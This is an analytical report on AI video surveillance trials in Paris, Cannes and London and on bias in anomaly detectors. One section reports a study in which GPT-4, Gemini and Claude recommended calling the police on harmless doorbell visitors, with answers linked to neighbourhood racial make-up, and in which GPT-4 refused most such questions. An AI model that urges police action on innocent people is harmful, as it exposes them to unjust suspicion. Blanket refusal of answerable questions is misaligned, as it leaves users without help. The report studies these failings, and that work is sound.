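Only 14 of RATP's 2,085 Olympic alerts, about one in 150, mattered to its security staff. Three-quarters of the alerts were correct, but many were triggered by RATP's own employees, who had good reason to be in the tunnels. RATP also had so many security and event teams in its stations that they often saw problems before the control room could tell them.

One person could account for several of the 1,222 correct alerts for closed zones, because RATP allowed the software to repeat an alert for the same camera, event and zone after 30 seconds. A worker who spent ten minutes in a closed zone could set off as many as 20 alerts.

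This staff traffic makes the software look better at finding trespassers than it was. Precision rises with the base rate, and people entered the closed zones often because some of them worked there. If RATP had been able to exclude its employees, there would have been fewer correct alerts but still 324 false ones. The harshest count, which treats only the 11 useful alerts as correct, gives a precision of about 3%. The real figure for trespassers must be higher, since RATP says the software also caught many passengers on the tracks, but nobody published the number needed to calculate it.

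#### Bags, buckets and benches

SNCF examined its Olympic alerts for abandoned objects more closely. Station furniture caused 94 of the 168 false alerts, and reflections, puddles or patches of light caused 35. Of the 102 correct alerts, 81 were for cleaning equipment, which left 21 objects worth checking, or 8% of all the abandoned-object alerts. None of the 21 led to an intervention. SNCF's three interventions during the Olympics were all for people in closed zones.

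SNCF also told the Comité d'évaluation that more than 80% of its 989 Olympic alerts, of all types, were correct, but by its own totals the share was at most 78%. It recorded 660 correct closed-zone alerts over all six events. Even if all of them had come during the Olympics, adding the 102 objects and 5 dense crowds would give only 767 correct alerts.

#### Two alarms a minute in Cannes

Cannes first used the software on 17 cameras during its film festival, from 14 to 26 May 2024. It raised 37,194 alarms, about two a minute, day and night, with a single police officer on duty to deal with them. Officers dealt with 25,639. The algorithms for closed zones and wrong-way movement worked, but the people they found in closed zones were all security guards from the festival building. The other algorithms failed in real crowds.

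Each camera in Cannes produced about 170 alarms a day. RATP, which watched 300 feeds at a time during the Olympics, received about one alert per feed every three days. The gap shows how much alert volume can differ between two users of this technology, but not that Wintics had the better software, because the products, places and events differed. Neither figure measures how many alerts were correct.

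#### High precision by choice

The good figures for crowds are partly due to the settings. Several operators asked for an alert only at very high densities, which is why Cannes recorded no crowding during the festival. RATP set the speed for crowd movement so high that it had no such alert during the Olympics, though it had had one earlier, at a Taylor Swift concert. SNCF had two in the entire trial. Settings like these reduce false alerts for staff, but they may also cause the system to miss real events, which the operators seldom checked for.

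### Where the errors came from

The laboratory tests did not predict these results well. In a real station, the cameras hang at different heights, the weather changes and people put things in front of the lens.

#### Perspective

Because a camera flattens a scene into two dimensions, the head and chest of a passenger standing near the platform edge can appear to be over the track, and the software then reports someone on the rails. An operator can redraw the detection zone to leave out the edge, but the smaller zone may miss someone sitting there with their legs over the side, who is in real danger. SNCF's software at first also treated passengers getting on or off a train as trespassers, because it could not detect the train's outline precisely enough.

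Crowds cause the opposite error. People who are standing in a closed zone can disappear behind others, and the software does not count them.

#### Weather and light

The operators set up their cameras in fine weather and had to switch some of them off for a while when it rained heavily at the start of the Olympics. At the Gare du Nord, puddles and extra furniture brought in for the Games set off false alerts for abandoned objects. Shadows and reflections also set off false intruder alerts. The software was supposed to work at night with infrared, but it performed much worse in the dark. This is a serious weakness because most people who go onto the tracks do so at night.

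At Vaires-sur-Marne, the Olympic water-sports venue, the police watched a large closed area on the other bank of the river. The Comité d’évaluation saw many false alerts there, caused by branches moving in the wind and by animals and insects that the software misidentified as people.

#### The position of the camera

A camera high on a wall is harder to steal or damage, but people look small from there and the software makes more mistakes. The Paris police found that the software miscounted tightly packed crowds for this reason. It also failed when the camera was too close to capture whole bodies. Results were better in station and metro corridors than in open spaces, perhaps because the corridor cameras were better placed. RATP's cameras hang no higher than about 2.7 metres.

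A knock or a maintenance visit can also turn a camera slightly, so that the polygon covers the wrong part of the scene and someone has to set it up again. Some of the police's temporary cameras sent their pictures over the mobile network, which could be too slow to deliver the frame rate the software needed.

#### Objects and their owners

The software often missed the owners of bags if they were sitting down, wore the same colour as the floor or wall, or had their legs behind their luggage. It also missed abandoned bags if a stranger was standing next to them, because it was not legally allowed to identify anyone and so could not tell the stranger from the owner. The software recognised personal luggage reliably only when the space around the luggage was empty, which is unusual in a busy station.

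Benches, signs, bins and cleaning machines worsened the results because they sit unattended all day. People who kept still, some of them homeless, also worsened the results.

#### Falls, fires and guns

The Paris police tried fall detection while setting up their cameras. The software mistook any roughly person-sized object for someone on the ground, so they dropped it before the real events began. It also had trouble with people who had sat or lain down on purpose. Wintics said everyone knew about these limits when the ministry awarded the contracts.

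For fire, both companies' products reacted to car headlights, flashing emergency lights and illuminated signs. Fountains set them off at sunrise and sunset.

In Cannes, the gun detector raised alarms for people who stretched out an arm or scratched their nose. It also missed some guns that police officers carried, especially those held close to the body. By the time of the Christmas market, the town had moved to lower cameras and better settings, and the software detected children's toy pistols and the rifles of soldiers on anti-terrorist patrol. It still confused guns with bag straps and pushchairs. The only alert that brought officers to the scene was for a blunt katana (a Japanese sword) won at a fairground stall.

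#### Learning to use it

People learned to use the software better during the trial, though the software did not learn. While SNCF was setting up its cameras, 437 of 662 alerts (66%) were false. Once the system was in use, the share fell to a little over 40%. Cannes also improved, with fewer false alerts, better-chosen cameras and a supplier on call.

Short events left little time to correct setup errors. At the Nice–Cannes marathon, the algorithm for detecting wrong-way movement had its directions reversed, and the race ended before anyone could fix it. At a music awards show, nobody had coordinated properly with the organisers, and some of the detection zones were in the wrong places.

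### Was it useful?

The software led to very few interventions that would not have happened otherwise. The Comité d’évaluation counts one by the Paris police, at Vaires-sur-Marne, although the police had reported 55 alerts that allowed them to take action. SNCF had seven. Six were for people in closed zones and one was for an abandoned object at the Gare du Nord, where staff sealed off the area and sent in a dog team. The only one in Cannes was the visit to the owner of the katana.

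RATP reported 62 interventions based directly on alerts. According to the Comité d'évaluation, these were cases that the screening room passed on to the control room, and only some led staff to intervene. Of the 62, 21 came from the Olympics and Paralympics. If the total covers the whole trial, two-thirds came from smaller events, which fits the view that the software was least useful when stations were full of police.

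#### The operators' case

All four operators wanted to keep using the software. Their best argument is that the Olympics were the wrong place to judge it, because police officers, soldiers and volunteers were everywhere and some cameras watched entrances where an officer was already standing. SNCF expects the software to handle many more cases in normal times. That is plausible, but the trial could not test it because the law allowed the software only at special events.

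The operators also point out that one detection can prevent a great deal of harm. SNCF's software spotted a person on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord who was prepared to climb under the front of a train. An accident there could have killed the person and stopped trains to London for hours during the Olympics.

About 14,000 abandoned objects a year lead SNCF to seal off part of a station. Its staff have 20 minutes to look into each one, and an early alert gives them a better chance of finding the owner before they have to stop the trains. RATP reports that the number of abandoned objects on its network rose by 263% between 2019 and 2023. So the railways most want help with abandoned objects, which the software handled badly. SNCF's staff did not seem to mind the errors much. Five of its six video operators wanted the tests to continue, and one of them said the false alerts did not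 bother him because he could always see what had caused them.

RATP says it also learned about dangerous behaviour on its tracks that it would otherwise have missed, and sent staff to deal with it. RATP halved its response time to alerts.

The Paris police were keen on the software in principle, but their officers were less so. One called it "perhaps the future, not the present". The police also wanted to be able to use it at short notice. During the Olympics, a stone marten damaged fibre-optic cables near the Château de Vincennes three nights in a row. Before they knew the cause, the police considered setting up a closed zone to catch the culprit, but the law did not quite cover the case and the paperwork would have taken too long. Officers identified the animal by watching the footage themselves.

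#### The verdict

The Comité d'évaluation concluded that the benefit was limited but real. In its view, the software helps most where there are too few officers to watch the whole area but enough to reach it in time. At Vaires-sur-Marne, for example, no patrols guarded the far bank, but officers on bicycles could get there quickly, and the police could send up a drone to check an alert first. The Comité calls the results for closed zones excellent when the camera is low and the light is good. It expects the most errors when a very high camera is used to detect abandoned objects.

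It did not recommend keeping or dropping the technology, and said that a trial of so few products at such unusual events could not settle the general question. Dumont and de La Gontrie agreed that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either choice, and proposed a longer trial with more freedom for operators to choose and adjust their software. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence on usefulness, but the trial was more conclusive on accuracy, at least for these products, because the errors with abandoned objects turned up at every operator that looked for them.

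### Willesden Green, London

Transport for London (TfL) tested a much longer list of events at Willesden Green Underground station in north-west London from October 2022 to the end of September 2023. TfL's own account of the trial is *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review* (PoC means proof of concept). Staff and specialists started with 77 possible uses and reduced them to 11 groups. Some resembled the French ones, such as people on the track, on the floor or in closed areas, and unattended bags.

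TfL's software also looked for things that would not have been legal to detect in the French trial. It sent an alert if someone sat on a bench for more than 10 minutes, waited in the ticket hall for more than 15 minutes, or stood over the yellow line on the platform for more than 30 seconds. It also looked for smoking, weapons, and raised arms, which it treated as a sign of aggression. Under the original plan, it collected information about fare evasion without sending live alerts. TfL later extended the trial by six months and focused more on fare evasion, using footage with faces unblurred.

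Supervisors at the station sorted the alerts into those that were correct and needed action, those that were correct but needed none, and those that were wrong. This is close to the French distinction between useful alerts, correct but useless ones, and false ones. TfL's example of a correct alert that needs no action is an employee in a closed area, although one of its principles for the trial was that the software could tell staff from customers.

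The known errors mostly concern behaviour. According to Techdirt's *Transport For London Adds AI To Its Cameras To Bust Fare Jumpers*, internal documents obtained by Wired show that the software flagged children as possible fare dodgers when they followed their parents through the barriers. It also could not tell a folding bicycle, which passengers may take on the train, from an ordinary one.

Aggression was even harder to detect. The Ministère de l'Intérieur's *Comparaison européenne et internationale sur les traitements algorithmiques en matière de vidéoprotection*, a French survey of eight European countries, reports that the software had difficulty spotting assaults and that several passengers set off the alert just by raising an arm. Police officers showed weapons to the cameras while the station was closed to train the software to recognise them. The survey concludes that the trial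 served mainly to refine the algorithms. It also says that the original purpose was to combat fare evasion, whereas TfL traces the idea to a group trying to reduce passenger injuries. TfL's account is first-hand, though fare evasion did become more important as the trial went on.

The equipment also caused problems. The station's cameras were about 20 years old, and the system broke down several times. Once, a graphics processor failed, and the team found out only because expected alerts did not appear. Another time, the system was offline for days because its SIM card had used up its data allowance. Such failures are easy to miss because the screen shows no alerts whether the station is quiet or the software has stopped working.

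After the trial, TfL's director of security, Siwan Hayward, told Time Out that the software had detected attempts at fare evasion and had given TfL better data on how people do it (*AI is being used to catch fare dodgers on the London Underground*, 2023). She did not say how many attempts it had missed or wrongly reported. TfL's next test was much narrower. ActonW3's *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms* (2025) describes software at Custom House, a station on the Docklands Light Railway, that looks for people and objects on the rails, ignores the trains and alerts the control centre. In January 2025, TfL was looking for other places to try similar systems.

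### Mannheim, Hamburg and Belgium

Two German cities have tried to detect behaviour directly. Mannheim started a pilot project in late 2018, and Hamburg began a three-month test in July 2023 on the Hansaplatz, a square in the St. Georg district. A survey by the Ministère de l'Intérieur describes the Hamburg software as looking for patterns of behaviour that typically point to a crime, without face recognition. The survey gives no count of alerts or errors for either city, so it can't show whether the software could tell a fight from a hug. It includes no results from Mannheim, although that project had been running for more than five years when the ministry finished the survey in March 2024.

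There is a little more evidence from Belgium, but it is second-hand. In a supplement to the Ministère de l'Intérieur's survey, Caroline Lequesne, a law lecturer who sat on the French evaluation committee, collects reports on police in Brussels who analyse live video. One source says that alarms swamp the police and that many are false, while press reports describe productivity gains. Neither the source nor the press reports give figures that would settle the matter.

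Lequesne also cites a Belgian news report on efforts to stop illegal dumping in two districts of Antwerp. Software searched recorded footage in three and a half hours, a task that would have taken an officer 70 hours, and helped the authorities issue 87 fines in three weeks. Because the software searches recordings, an officer has time to look at each case before acting. Antwerp's police have since announced plans to install cameras in 2025 that recognise violent behaviour and alert officers live, as part of a project to protect the city's Jewish community.

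### Which events work

Alerts for entry into closed zones have the best record. RATP and SNCF had similar precision in different stations, but they used the same software. Cannes provides stronger evidence because it used another company's product and also found that the alerts that worked were those for closed zones and wrong-way movement. There is similar evidence from London, where night staff at Willesden Green asked TfL to turn off all alerts except those for people on the track while the station was closed. TfL also chose to monitor the track at Custom House. Someone in a closed zone or on the track is either working or in danger, so the software can flag them without identifying what they are doing.

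Crowd density alerts had even higher precision, at about 90% for both RATP and the Paris police, but they were of little use to security staff because dense crowds form at exits and ticket machines, where employees can usually see them. RATP and SNCF were more interested in using the alerts to manage passenger flow, which the law did not cover as a stand-alone purpose.

For abandoned objects, precision ranged from 22% to 38% in Paris, and there were no convincing alerts in Cannes during its festival. Better training on each station's furniture and cleaning equipment might remove many of the errors, as RATP hopes, but it would not help the software identify a bag's owner.

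Alerts that depended on a posture or gesture were the least reliable. The software in Cannes classified an outstretched arm as a gun, and the software in London classified a raised arm as aggression. Guns and assaults are also very rare, which lowers precision further.

Both trials used software available between 2022 and 2024. Newer products that combine video with a language model may recognize gestures better, and the Comité d’évaluation expects them to be very capable, but neither trial tested one. Antwerp's violence detection therefore needs a public trial that also counts how often people raise their arms for reasons other than violence.

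## Who gets flagged, and why?

Video anomaly detection can flag some harmless people far more often than others, even when nobody intends it to. Wheelchair users and homeless people are the clearest examples. The trials in France and London cannot show how large the differences are, because the operators counted alerts by type of event rather than by who triggered them. Most of the evidence comes from the labels in research datasets, audits of trained models and an experiment with doorbell videos.

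### Whom human operators watch

Human camera operators singled out some groups more than others long before software took over part of their work. In the 1990s, the criminologists Clive Norris and Gary Armstrong spent almost 600 hours in three British CCTV control rooms and noted whom the operators chose to follow. Their book *The Maximum Surveillance Society* (1999) covers 888 such choices. About nine in ten of the targets were men. Operators followed black people between one and a half and two and a half times as often as their share of the local population would predict. They had no obvious reason for following 68% of the black people they picked, compared with 35% of the white people.

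The local population is a rough baseline, since the people on a high street at night are not a representative sample of residents. The figures for "no obvious reason" are stronger evidence because the comparison is only among people the operators had already picked.

A detector that flagged one group one and a half times as often as another would be unfair, but it might still be fairer than the operator it assists. Any bias in the software would affect every feed it watches, which can be hundreds, while an operator follows one person at a time. The operator's bias can also add to the software's, because the software selects who appears on the screen and the operator then decides whom to pursue.

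### Rare bodies and rare movements

A model that learns what is normal from training footage gives high anomaly scores to whatever is rare in that footage, including some people. The UCSD Pedestrian dataset, a widely used research benchmark, comes from two fixed cameras above walkways at the University of California, San Diego. Its normal footage shows people walking. Its anomalies include cyclists, skaters, small carts, people who cross the walkway or step onto the grass, and a few people in wheelchairs.

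Other campus datasets have similar labels. The example anomalies in *ADOC*, which consists of 24 continuous hours of video from one camera, include a mobility scooter, a person with an umbrella and a person on the grass. Avenue, filmed at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, has 21 test clips, and the university's *Avenue Dataset* gives a strange action, a wrong direction and an abnormal object as examples of its anomalies. According to SVIP Lab's *ShanghaiTech Campus dataset (Anomaly Detection)*, Avenue's 47 abnormal events include loitering, running and throwing things. SVIP Lab found no chasing or brawling in the existing datasets, which researchers were already using to test detectors, so it added both to its own.

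These labels suited their original purpose, which was to test whether a model detects anything that differs from its training footage, as a wheelchair does. But the labels also determine what counts as a mistake. When a model flags a wheelchair user in the UCSD footage, the benchmark counts a true positive, and a model that did not flag wheelchairs would score lower. Developers therefore get better scores for models that make an error a station manager would want removed.

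#### How a low error rate can hide a large gap

Suppose a station camera records 10,000 harmless tracks, each the path of one person through the picture, and the model gives the highest scores to the 20 tracks of wheelchair users. If staff set the threshold so that 1% of tracks raise an alert, the 100 alerts will include all 20 wheelchair users and 80 of the other 9,980 people, or 0.8%. The overall false-positive rate is only 1%, but a wheelchair user is about 125 times as likely as anyone else to set off a false alert.

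The usual remedy for too many false alerts is to raise the threshold. In this example, that makes the gap wider.

| Overall false-positive rate | Alerts | Wheelchair users flagged | Other people flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 20 of 20 | 480 of 9,980 (4.8%) | 21 to 1 |
| 1% | 100 | 20 of 20 | 80 of 9,980 (0.8%) | 125 to 1 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 20 of 20 | 30 of 9,980 (0.3%) | 333 to 1 |
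| 0.2% | 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 9,980 | No upper limit |

In general, if a group makes up a share g of the harmless people and the software flags all of its members, the gap is

gap = (1 − g) ÷ (F − g)

where F is the overall false-positive rate and is larger than g. The smaller the difference between F and g, the larger the gap. At 0.2%, the software looks excellent on paper, and every person it wrongly flags is a wheelchair user.

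Real scores vary more than in this example. If only 10 of the 20 wheelchair users scored above the 1% threshold, the gap would fall to about 55 to 1, which is still large. The same arithmetic applies to anyone who moves in a way that is uncommon at a particular place, such as someone on crutches or pushing their belongings in a trolley.

Adding wheelchair users to the training footage would help little if they make up only 0.2% of it, because a model that scores by probability will still assign them a low probability. Developers would have to include far more wheelchair users than appear in the camera's normal footage, or train with weak supervision on videos that show wheelchair users and are labeled "normal".

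Event rules can affect disabled people in another way. France's Défenseure des droits, an independent official who defends people's rights, told the Comité d'évaluation that software might treat equipment that disabled people need as an unauthorised object. She described this as a risk, not as something that had happened in the trial.

### Living in public space

Some people set off more alerts because they are on camera for longer. Suppose the software wrongly flags a person about once in every 10,000 minutes of being in view. A commuter who spends ten minutes a day in the station would be wrongly flagged about once every 1,000 days. A homeless person who spends ten hours a day there would be wrongly flagged about once every 17 days, which is 60 times as often, even though the software's error rate per minute is the same for both.

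Rules about waiting time widen this difference. TfL set such rules for the benches and the ticket hall at Willesden Green. Most passengers leave when their train comes, while a person with nowhere to go may stay all afternoon. An alert for that person is correct under the settings, so it isn't counted as an error.

Before the French trial, a group of deputies in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, also feared that the software would pick out behaviour typical of homeless people. In the reasons for an amendment, they argued that surveillance of public space falls mainly on people who live much of their lives outdoors, often because they have little money. They wanted the law to refer explicitly to "discriminatory" biases.

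The government then left loitering off the list of permitted events, which removed the most obvious way for this to happen. Homeless people set off alerts anyway, because the software sometimes mistook people who were sitting or keeping still for abandoned objects. The deputies had expected trouble from software that judges behaviour, but these alerts came from software meant to look for luggage.

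#### How often it happened

The Comité d'évaluation calls this a more serious error than mistaking a bench or a bucket for a bag, but gives no count. SNCF's figures for the Olympics give a rough upper limit. SNCF attributed all but 39 of its 168 false abandoned-object alerts to furniture, reflections, puddles or light. If SNCF categorized these alerts correctly, people account for at most 39 of its 270 abandoned-object alerts in that period, or 14%. The true figure could be much lower. This limit doesn't apply to RATP, which published no such breakdown.

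#### What the committee concluded about discrimination

The committee found no case in which an operator had used the software in a discriminatory way. It considered where operators used the software as well as what the software flagged. An operator could single out a group by watching only the stadium stand where younger or poorer supporters sat, for instance, and a transport company could do so by choosing particular stations. The committee points out that the metro stations Bir-Hakeim and Porte d'Aubervilliers have different passengers. RATP's choices had a neutral explanation, since it picked stations near large gatherings or where many lines meet, such as Châtelet and République.

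The operators also denied any bias, arguing that the software detects every kind of person who enters a closed zone, starting with their own employees. SNCF added that only administrators can change the settings, so a video operator cannot redraw a zone to target somebody.

These are good answers to the charge of deliberate targeting, but they don't settle whether the software makes more mistakes about some people than others. The alerts for employees in RATP's tunnels show that a zone rule applies to staff as well as strangers. They aren't evidence about the abandoned-object detector, which mistook people for luggage.

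In its discussion of discrimination, the committee writes that mistaking people seated beside luggage for objects could lead to more targeting of homeless people if somebody diverted the software from its legal purpose. This understates the problem, because an alert puts the person on an operator's screen even if everyone follows the law. Someone who sits in the same corner every day may set off an alert each time.

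The Défenseure des droits accepted that the short list of permitted events helps to prevent discrimination. That is probably right for most of the list. A crowd-density detector reveals little about any one person, whereas loitering detection would have flagged homeless people by design.

The public seems to share some of the concern. In a December 2024 survey of 1,005 people for the committee, 81% favoured AI cameras that spot risky situations without identifying anyone, but 54% thought AI cameras could lead to discrimination.

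### Crime footage and its backgrounds

A model trained on videos of crime can also learn what the places in them look like and what kind of picture the cameras produce. Sultani and colleagues collected the abnormal videos in UCF-Crime by searching YouTube and LiveLeak, a site known for violent footage, with search terms in several languages. The 13 categories are abuse, arrest, arson, assault, burglary, explosion, fighting, road accidents, robbery, shooting, shoplifting, stealing and vandalism. These videos show events that a camera recorded and somebody chose to upload, so they are not a representative sample of crime or of the places where a city might install the software.

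The normal and abnormal videos come from different cameras and settings. A model can therefore reduce its training loss by learning to distinguish those cameras and settings, without learning much about robbery.

#### An audit of ordinary footage

To test for this, Abdulaziz and Bondarev (2026), in *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, labelled the UCF-Crime videos for twelve either/or properties. Some concern the recording, such as its resolution and colour encoding. Others concern the scene, such as whether it is indoors or outdoors and how crowded it is. They then took only the frames in which nothing abnormal happens, averaged each video's scores over those frames, and calculated

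b = P(score in group 1 > score in group 2) + ½ × P(the scores are equal)

P is the probability for one video drawn at random from each group. If a property makes no difference to the scores, b is 0.5. Since none of the frames shows an anomaly, any other value means the model responds to the property itself or to something correlated with it.

Resolution affected the scores of every model examined, with b between 0.56 and 0.71. Colour encoding had a larger effect on some models, with b between 0.17 and 0.47. A value of 0.17 means that videos with one encoding outscored videos with the other in 83% of comparisons, although all the footage was harmless. The width of the camera's view made practically no difference. Crowd density and the type of location affected most models, but less strongly, and the type of location that scored higher varied between models.

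The effect seems to come largely from the backbone, the ready-made network that turns video into numbers before the detector scores it. When Abdulaziz and Bondarev trained a minimal detector on three different backbones, its scores were skewed in the same directions as those of the more elaborate detectors. A developer who uses a ready-made backbone may therefore build this sensitivity into the detector.

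We can roughly estimate what such values could mean for people on camera by assuming that scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, and that the threshold flags 1% of the harmless videos in the lower-scoring group.

| Share of comparisons that the higher-scoring group wins | Harmless videos flagged in that group |
|---|---|
| 50% (no effect) | 1% |
| 60% | 2.5% |
| 71% (largest value for resolution) | 6% |
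| 83% (largest value for colour encoding) | 16% |

Real anomaly scores don't follow a bell curve exactly, so these figures only indicate the scale. They show how two shops whose customers behave identically could get very different numbers of false alerts because their cameras differ.

Abdulaziz and Bondarev report that the effect mostly cancels out in the benchmark score, because a property that raises the scores of normal frames usually raises those of abnormal frames too. The effect remains for people filmed by a camera whose footage scores high all day, and the two researchers warn that such a camera could become a permanent false alarm. Setting the threshold separately for each camera, as the French operators did, would remove much of the difference that a single citywide threshold would leave in place.

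#### Removing the background

A related study tried to reduce the problem by making a model pay less attention to the background. Abdulaziz, Al-Abri and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing to Debias*, divide each frame into a grid of small squares, called patches, and follow each patch through a short stretch of video. They estimate how much motion it contains by comparing the clip with the same clip in reverse:

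m = ½ × ||x − x_rev||

The network describes the patch as x and its reversed version as x_rev. A bare wall looks the same in both directions, so its m is close to zero, while a punch looks different when reversed and has a higher m. Training pushes the model to keep patches with a high m and discard the rest.

They then averaged the distance between b and 0.5 across the scene properties. An average of zero would mean no sensitivity to the scene. The table gives results for two widely used backbones, VideoMAEv2 and I3D.

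| Model | With VideoMAEv2 | With I3D |
|---|---|---|
| UR-DMU, the starting point | 0.113 | 0.093 |
| UR-DMU with the patch method | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| Minimal detector | 0.086 | 0.096 |
| PiVAD | 0.084 | 0.064 |

The patch method reduced the average by 0.013 with both backbones. In comparisons between harmless videos, the video from the higher-scoring group now scored higher about 60% of the time with VideoMAEv2, down from 61%. Switching from VideoMAEv2 to I3D had a larger effect than the new method, and PiVAD, which has no patch method, was less sensitive to the scene with either backbone. The figures come from training runs with a single random seed and have no margin of error, so part of a difference this small could be chance. Abdulaziz and colleagues call the reduction modest and do not present the method as a solution.

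The ethical reason given for the work is that a model may come to treat ordinary life in poor or minority neighbourhoods as suspicious if those neighbourhoods are over-represented in footage of robbery and assault. The argument is plausible, and the audit supports its first step, that models respond to the setting. But the audit did not measure the income or ethnicity of any neighbourhood, so it cannot show that residents of poor or minority neighbourhoods set off more false alerts.

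Attention to motion also disadvantages people who move unusually. When a model ignores the background and scores only the person, a man's limp has more influence on the anomaly score.

### Calling the police on a doorbell video

Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) did look at neighbourhoods in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, an experiment with 928 real videos from Ring, Amazon's brand of doorbell and home security cameras. Owners in the areas around Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York had shared the videos in 2019 on Neighbors, Ring's social media app. Each video lasted less than a minute and showed one person. Annotators recorded what the person was doing, whether it was day or night, and the person's apparent gender and skin tone. They labelled 39% of the videos as showing a theft or a break-in. The researchers took the racial make-up of each neighbourhood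 from census data.

The researchers gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet up to ten frames from each video. They asked whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether somebody should call the police. They asked each question three times, and neither question mentioned the location.

| Result | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered that a crime was happening | 0.5% | 0% | 12% |
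| Recommended calling the police | 20% | 46% | 44% |
| Recommended it when the video showed no crime | 12% | 39% | 43% |

The GPT-4 figures leave out its refusals, which made up 81% of its responses to the question about the police.

#### Inconsistent answers

All three models recommended calling the police far more often than they identified a crime in the video. In one video, a visitor waited at a door for an answer. GPT-4 replied that no crime appeared to be happening and that the person was reading some papers. When asked whether to call the police, it recommended doing so because the person was "suspiciously lingering" and seemed to be going through someone else's mail.

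The wording may have made this more likely. Both questions described "an unfamiliar person near someone's home", which fits any courier as well as a burglar.

The models also gave different types of answer for the same videos. GPT-4 and Gemini differed on 30% of them, Gemini and Claude on 65%, and GPT-4 and Claude on 77%. Each model's answers were fairly consistent when the researchers repeated a question. Whether a model recommended calling the police about a visitor therefore depended heavily on which company's model the researchers used.

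Much of what influenced the models' answers had little to do with crime. All three were more likely to recommend calling the police when the footage was shot at night. Visitors who came to the door and left at once affected Gemini's answers about as strongly as thefts and break-ins did. Some of those visitors may have run away, but people delivering leaflets also leave at once.

#### The link to race

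None of the models was more likely to recommend calling the police on people with darker skin. Gemini was slightly less likely to do so, partly because it gave more ambiguous answers about them. Jain and colleagues suspect that developers had worked to reduce skin-tone bias because researchers had paid it so much attention.

The neighbourhood did matter, but the effect was not clear for all three models. The researchers used a regression to estimate the effect of the share of white residents while holding other factors constant. These included the activity, the time of day, the person's skin tone and gender, and local incomes and house prices. From the bottom to the top of the scale for the share of white residents, the estimated chance of a recommendation to call the police fell by 31 percentage points for GPT-4 and 16 for Gemini. The estimated fall for Claude was 9 points, which was too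 uncertain to count as a difference.

In the raw rates, however, no model recommended calling the police significantly more often in non-white-majority neighbourhoods than in white-majority ones when a video showed no crime. When a video did show a crime, Gemini recommended calling the police more often in white-majority neighbourhoods (65% compared with 52%). The study therefore supports an association between neighbourhood race and the models' answers among otherwise similar videos, but it does not show that people in minority neighbourhoods received more false alarms overall.

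GPT-4's result needs particular care because the videos it covers may not resemble those left out. The model refused so often that its regression covers only 257 videos, and it refused more often for videos from neighbourhoods with fewer white residents.

In white-majority neighbourhoods, Claude recommended calling the police for 48% of the videos with a crime and 42% of those without one. In the other neighbourhoods, the figures were 45.4% and 45.1%, so its recommendations there were almost unrelated to whether a crime had occurred.

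The models could only have learned about the neighbourhood from the pictures, perhaps from the houses, gardens and streets. This resembles the sensitivity to background that Abdulaziz and Bondarev found in very different models. It also makes the bias hard to remove, because a developer who can test a model by changing the gender in a written prompt cannot change the "whiteness" of a street in a video without changing anything else.

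Jain and colleagues also compared the phrases the models used. Gemini was more likely to say someone was "casing the property" for minority neighbourhoods, and GPT-4 mentioned delivery workers more often for white ones. These differences don't support a strong conclusion, because the phrases that stood out in Gemini's answers for white neighbourhoods included "house for burglary".

The percentages describe only this collection of videos, not everyday footage from front-door cameras. People had posted the videos because something about them seemed worth sharing, and the researchers picked some of them by hand to include more people with darker skin. The models are also several generations old, and their developers have since replaced them. The study is evidence that a capable model can link a place with suspicion without being told where the place is, but it doesn't show buyers how a current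 product behaves.

It also does not show that skin-colour bias has been solved. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 test by Fraser and Kiritchenko, who had models write captions for AI-generated pictures of crime-related scenes. Captions for pictures of black men were more likely to mention violence and to describe weapons that were not there.

### Can a detector be free of bias?

One answer is to give the software less information about people. Danesh Pazho and colleagues claim that using skeletons removes demographic bias. Sellers of purely statistical detectors could similarly argue that their software has no information about race or disability and only measures what is unusual.

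Using skeletons removes some sources of bias. A model that receives neither the background nor skin colour cannot associate a run-down street with robbery or react directly to skin colour. This is an advantage for the problems that the doorbell experiment and the UCF-Crime audit revealed.

Reducing people to skeletons does not prevent a model from flagging them for moving in a rare way, because a skeleton keeps posture and gait. In the example of the 10,000 tracks, the model can flag all 20 wheelchair users without any information about disability. Removing everything else may even give unusual movement more weight.

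A skeleton also depends on an earlier program finding the person and placing the points correctly. In the French trial, the software overlooked some luggage owners because of their posture or the colour of their clothes. Clothing can therefore affect the result before the skeleton is made, even though the skeleton leaves it out. Such errors seem likely to be more common for people whose bodies are partly hidden by a wheelchair, a blanket or loose clothing, though this would need testing.

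Rules about closed zones are easier to defend as neutral, because the software only needs to locate a person and the same line applies to everyone. But someone chooses where to draw that line. The zone might surround a live railway track, where an alert protects whoever enters, or the only warm corner of a station, where it would mostly flag people who need somewhere warm.

The doorbell experiment shows the risk of checking for only one kind of bias. An audit limited to skin tone would have found no evidence that any of the three models recommended calling the police more often for darker-skinned people, and would have missed the association with neighbourhood.

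### The missing error rates

To compare groups, an auditor needs to know how many harmless people from each group passed the camera and how many of them set off an alert. The French operators published neither number for any group, so their figures do not show how often the software flagged homeless people compared with other seated passengers, or wheelchair users compared with people on foot. They also give no breakdown by age, sex or ethnicity. RATP reported that it had observed no bias, but it had no such comparison to support this.

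The law banned biometric processing in the trial, so the software could not have sorted people into groups. But someone could have answered the simplest questions by reviewing a sample of footage and counting, for example, how many of the false alerts for abandoned objects showed a person.

The research audits leave other gaps. Abdulaziz and Bondarev compared recordings and scenes, not people. Jain and colleagues compared people by skin tone and gender, but not by age or disability, and they tested general-purpose models instead of a detector that a police force or a railway had installed.

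The standard UCSD benchmark can't be used to measure how often models wrongly flag wheelchair users, because it labels people in wheelchairs as anomalies and scores flagging them as correct. Someone would first have to relabel the footage.

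## How is it used against people on purpose?

Lower error rates would not help people whom the system's owner wants to flag. If a police force wants to know about every protest as soon as it forms, a more accurate detector helps the police and leaves the protesters worse off. The evidence for this kind of use varies in quality, and much of it comes from product documents, which show what a company offered but not whether anyone used it.

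### Protest and ethnicity alerts in China

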